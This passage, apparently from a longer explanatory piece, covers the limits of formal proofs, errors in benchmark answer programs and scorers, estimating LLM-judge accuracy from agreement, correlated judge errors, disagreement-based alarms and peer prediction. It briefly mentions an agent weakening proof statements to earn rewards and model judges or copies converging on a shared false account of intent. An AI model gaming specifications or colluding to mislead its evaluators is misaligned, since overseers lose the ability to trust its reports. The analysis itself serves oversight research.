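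They do need to trust the statement and the model of the computer it relies on. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs assume each program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V chip, with a simplified version of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. The proofs apply to 239 entry points, so the libraries can still have bugs elsewhere. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover faulty hardware.

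The property is also narrow, since a program that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a payment program can credit the wrong account without crashing.

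A proof can exclude such a bug only if someone has written the rule down. Claude did prove one property of this kind, that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of the language. That proof depends on the description being correct, so the team compared the interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 mismatches were all known edge cases.

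### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the formal verification company Runtime Verification, give an example of a formal statement that fails to capture the original claim. They start with the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. A language model translated the claim into formal mathematics and made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion follows from that condition. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof of the translated claim, although the original is false.

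Such mistranslations are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid code, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study they cite, language-model judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications. If developers rely on a judge to check the statement, they still need gold labels to measure the judge's accuracy.

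An agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement until it is easy to prove. Taking the statements from existing fuzz tests probably limited this risk in Anthropic's project.

A formal property can express some safety rules, such as a rule that a program never writes outside a particular folder. The harmlessness of a chatbot's advice is much harder to specify formally, because people would first have to agree on a definition of harm that settles the borderline cases. Intent is hard to specify because nobody can yet say what pattern of computation in a neural network amounts to an intention to deceive.

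### Reference answers written by programs

Many benchmarks use a program to calculate the answers instead of asking people. This avoids careless mistakes, but an error in the program can affect every case of the same kind, much as faulty software tests rejected correct code in SWE-bench Verified.

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules to particular cases. One of them, RuleArena Tax, asks how much tax a person owes. On the tax form, filers subtract line 21 from line 18 and enter zero if the result is negative, but the benchmark's program never replaced negative results with zero. In one case, it carried forward −1,090 instead of 0 and calculated a refund of $387, when the person owed $703. Correcting this step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

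A scoring program can also reject correct answers even when the reference answer is right. LegalBench's scorer for a set of tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read "$259,487.13" as 25,948,713. It also rejected every whole-number answer when the correct answer was zero. Xiao and Cai rescored the same replies from three models.

| Model | RuleArena Tax, original | RuleArena Tax, corrected | LegalBench tax questions, original | LegalBench tax questions, corrected |
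|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 of 300 | 224 of 300 | 8 of 96 | 91 of 96 |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 of 300 | 261 of 300 | 9 of 96 | 87 of 96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 of 300 | 220 of 300 | 8 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

A score of 8 out of 96 looks suspicious, but the error in RuleArena Tax was harder to notice because the scores were plausible and the models' ranking stayed the same.

Comparing a program's output with a known answer can miss errors too. In another benchmark, a taxpayer called Alice supports her father, Bob, and the law allows an exemption of $2,000 for each of them, or $4,000 in total. The reference program counted Bob twice and Alice not at all, which gives the same total. Someone who reused the program for a taxpayer with no dependants would get the wrong exemption. Running a program again doesn't reveal such errors, because it repeats them.

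Some benchmarks give models calculated answers as solved steps in a longer task. Xiao and Cai tested the effect of errors in these steps on 69 bankruptcy problems from OpenExempt, a benchmark about which assets a debtor can protect. Haiku 5.5 solved 50 problems when given the published intermediate amounts, 68 when given corrected amounts, and 69 when given none. The other two models solved at least 64 in every condition, so the faulty steps clearly harmed only Haiku.

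The audit doesn't show how common these errors are, because the researchers chose benchmarks and cases they could inspect closely. They also relied partly on language models to interpret the rules, without experts in tax or law.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If no program can check the answers, several judges can answer the same questions. Suppose that three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

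A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = [1 ± √(2A − 1)] / 2

If each pair of judges agrees on 82% of questions, the square root is 0.8, and each judge's accuracy, a, is either 0.9 or 0.1. We can't tell which from agreement alone, because judges who are right 10% of the time agree as often as judges who are right 90% of the time. If we assume the judges do better than chance, each is 90% accurate.

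Two judges would be enough for this calculation, but a third allows their accuracies to differ. Write cᵢ for 2aᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. For any two judges, 2A − 1 equals the product of their c values. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 86% of questions, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%. The products are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, so

c₁² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81

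This makes c₁ 0.9 and judge 1 95% accurate. The same steps give 90% and 80% for the other two.

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the general method to estimate doctors' error rates from their conflicting assessments of the same patients. It gives each observer a separate error rate for each true answer. It starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates the error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve it, and repeats until the estimates settle.

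### Judges that make the same mistakes

The calculation fails if the judges' errors are not independent. Suppose all three judges make the same mistakes on 20% of questions and are right on the rest. They agree every time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 100%, although their true accuracy is 80%.

A milder overlap in errors also makes the estimate too high. Suppose all three are wrong on the same 10% of questions and make independent mistakes on 10% of the rest. Each is 81% accurate, but any two agree on 83.8% of questions, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 91%.

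Language models share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a test of nine judges on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula used earlier for several replies to one prompt gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the nine votes are about as informative as 2.18 independent ones.

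*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges on 1,133 RewardBench pairs, with an average correlation of 0.206, were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. The judges' errors still overlapped when the models came from different families or used different styles of prompt.

Some of this overlap may come from wrong gold labels, since good judges will all be marked wrong on a mislabelled item. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong, the share that the item-response audit flagged in RewardBench. Judges that are 90% accurate and make independent mistakes will then have an apparent error correlation of about 0.21, which is enough to explain the whole measured value. If the judges are 75% accurate, the correlation is only about 0.05. Correlated failures can therefore be a sign of shared mistakes among the judges or of errors in the gold labels.

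When models make the same errors, wrong labels are an unlikely explanation if later events settle the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation must come from surprising events, which make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But surprises affect human forecasters too, so their lower correlation suggests that the models' errors also have other causes in common.

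Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, as do models from the same developer.

Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. But you need an answer key to find out which model is best, or which is right on a given question.

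Agreement is even weaker evidence on questions of intent. Judges that read the same transcript see the same misleading evidence, so role-play that looks like deception can fool them all. On questions of value, judges may agree because they learned the same opinion from similar training data. If they disagree, as the physicians in HealthBench often did, it isn't clear that either side has made an error for the formula to count.

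### Alarms that need no answer key

Disagreement can prove more than agreement. If two judges give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, whether or not their errors are independent.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an alarm based on this fact. The user sets a requirement, for example that every judge must be right on more than half of the items with each possible answer. A program then goes through the possible answer keys, described by how many items have each answer. If no key would let all the judges meet the requirement, at least one of them must be failing it, although the alarm can't show which.

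The paper's example uses 25 pairs of chatbot replies from MT-Bench. For each pair, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's developers each judged which reply was better or whether the two were tied.

| | Panel: A | Panel: B | Panel: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4: B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4: tie | 1 | 6 | 3 |

These counts shouldn't set off the alarm at the 50% requirement, although Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they should. If the panel was right every time, GPT-4 was right on 3 of the 4 items where A was better, 10 of the 18 where B was better, and all 3 ties. Both judges would then meet the requirement, so the counts can't prove that either failed it.

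The judges disagree on nine items, so they made at least nine mistakes between them, and at least one of them made five or more. They therefore can't both be more than 80% accurate.

Scored against the majority answer of other human experts, both judges failed the 50% requirement. GPT-4 was right on only one of the four items where A was better, and the panel was right on only one of seven ties. Disagreement alone isn't enough to reveal these failures. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, a 2024 forerunner, gives an example in which models graded another model's arithmetic. The alarm did not go off there either, because some possible answer keys would have given every grader a passing score.

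The same logic can expose faults in a set of labels. Xiao and Cai looked for identical inputs with different labels in PolicyGuardBench, whose labels record whether an AI agent broke a rule. They found 60 groups of such inputs among the 11,545 test items. Any method that always gives the same answer to the same input must therefore disagree with at least 61 labels. That is only 0.5% of the test set, and the check doesn't show which labels are wrong.

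This kind of alarm requires no assumptions about how errors arise, but it requires every item to have a right answer. Judges that make all the same mistakes never set it off. On a question of values, an alarm may show only that the judges hold different views.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction gives judges a reason to report what they think by rewarding each report according to how well it predicts another judge's report on the same item. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005 for situations such as product reviews, where nobody can check whether a reviewer is honest.

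Paying judges simply to agree doesn't work, because they can all call every reply harmless. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) addressed this by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. In a simple version of their rule, a judge's score is

(1 if the two judges' reports on the same item match, otherwise 0) − (1 if their reports on two different items match, otherwise 0)

Suppose both judges call reply 1 harmful, the first calls reply 2 harmful, and the second calls reply 3 harmless. The first judge gets 1 for the match on reply 1, minus 0 because the labels on replies 2 and 3 differ, for a score of 1. If the second judge had called reply 3 harmful too, the score would be 1 − 1 = 0, because the match on reply 1 could reflect a habit of calling everything harmful.

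The table gives average scores for two judges who are each 90% accurate and make independent mistakes, when half of the replies are harmful.

| What the judges report | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| One is honest, the other always reports "harmless" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always report "harmless" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
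| One is honest, the other reports the opposite of its view | 0.18 | 0.50 | −0.32 |
| Both report the opposite of their views | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Both call the longer half of the replies harmful | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If one judge is honest, the other scores highest by being honest too. If length is unrelated to harm, a judge who switches to reporting length while the other stays honest will average a score of 0. But if both judges report length, they score higher than honest judges do, because they never make independent mistakes about length.

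Peer prediction can therefore show that two judges are responding to something in common, but not that they are responding to the truth. People might struggle to coordinate on length without talking to each other, but language models that learned similar habits from similar data could do so, and the measurements of shared errors suggest that this is a real risk.

Internal Coherence Maximization, from the previous section, has a related weakness. Subtracting the matches between different items would stop it from favoring uniform labels, but it could still favor labels that follow a noticeable feature, such as the professor's endorsement that other label-free methods picked up.

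The reward is weaker when harmful replies are rare. If 5% of replies are harmful, honest judges with the same accuracy still match on 82% of items, but their reports on different items now match about 76% of the time. The average score falls from 0.32 to 0.06, so it takes many more items to distinguish an honest judge from one that always reports "harmless".

The rule also doesn't distinguish honest judges from two judges who both reverse their answers. A few trusted labels would show whether the answers are reversed, as they did for the unsupervised probes.

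On questions of value, peer prediction rewards a judge for reporting the opinion it expects its peers to report, so a judge with an unusual but defensible view of harm can score higher by hiding it. On questions of intent, the problem is that other judges may have no independent evidence of what a model meant to do. Copies of the model might have such evidence, but if they were rewarded for matching each other, the reward would be just as high when they all gave the same false account.
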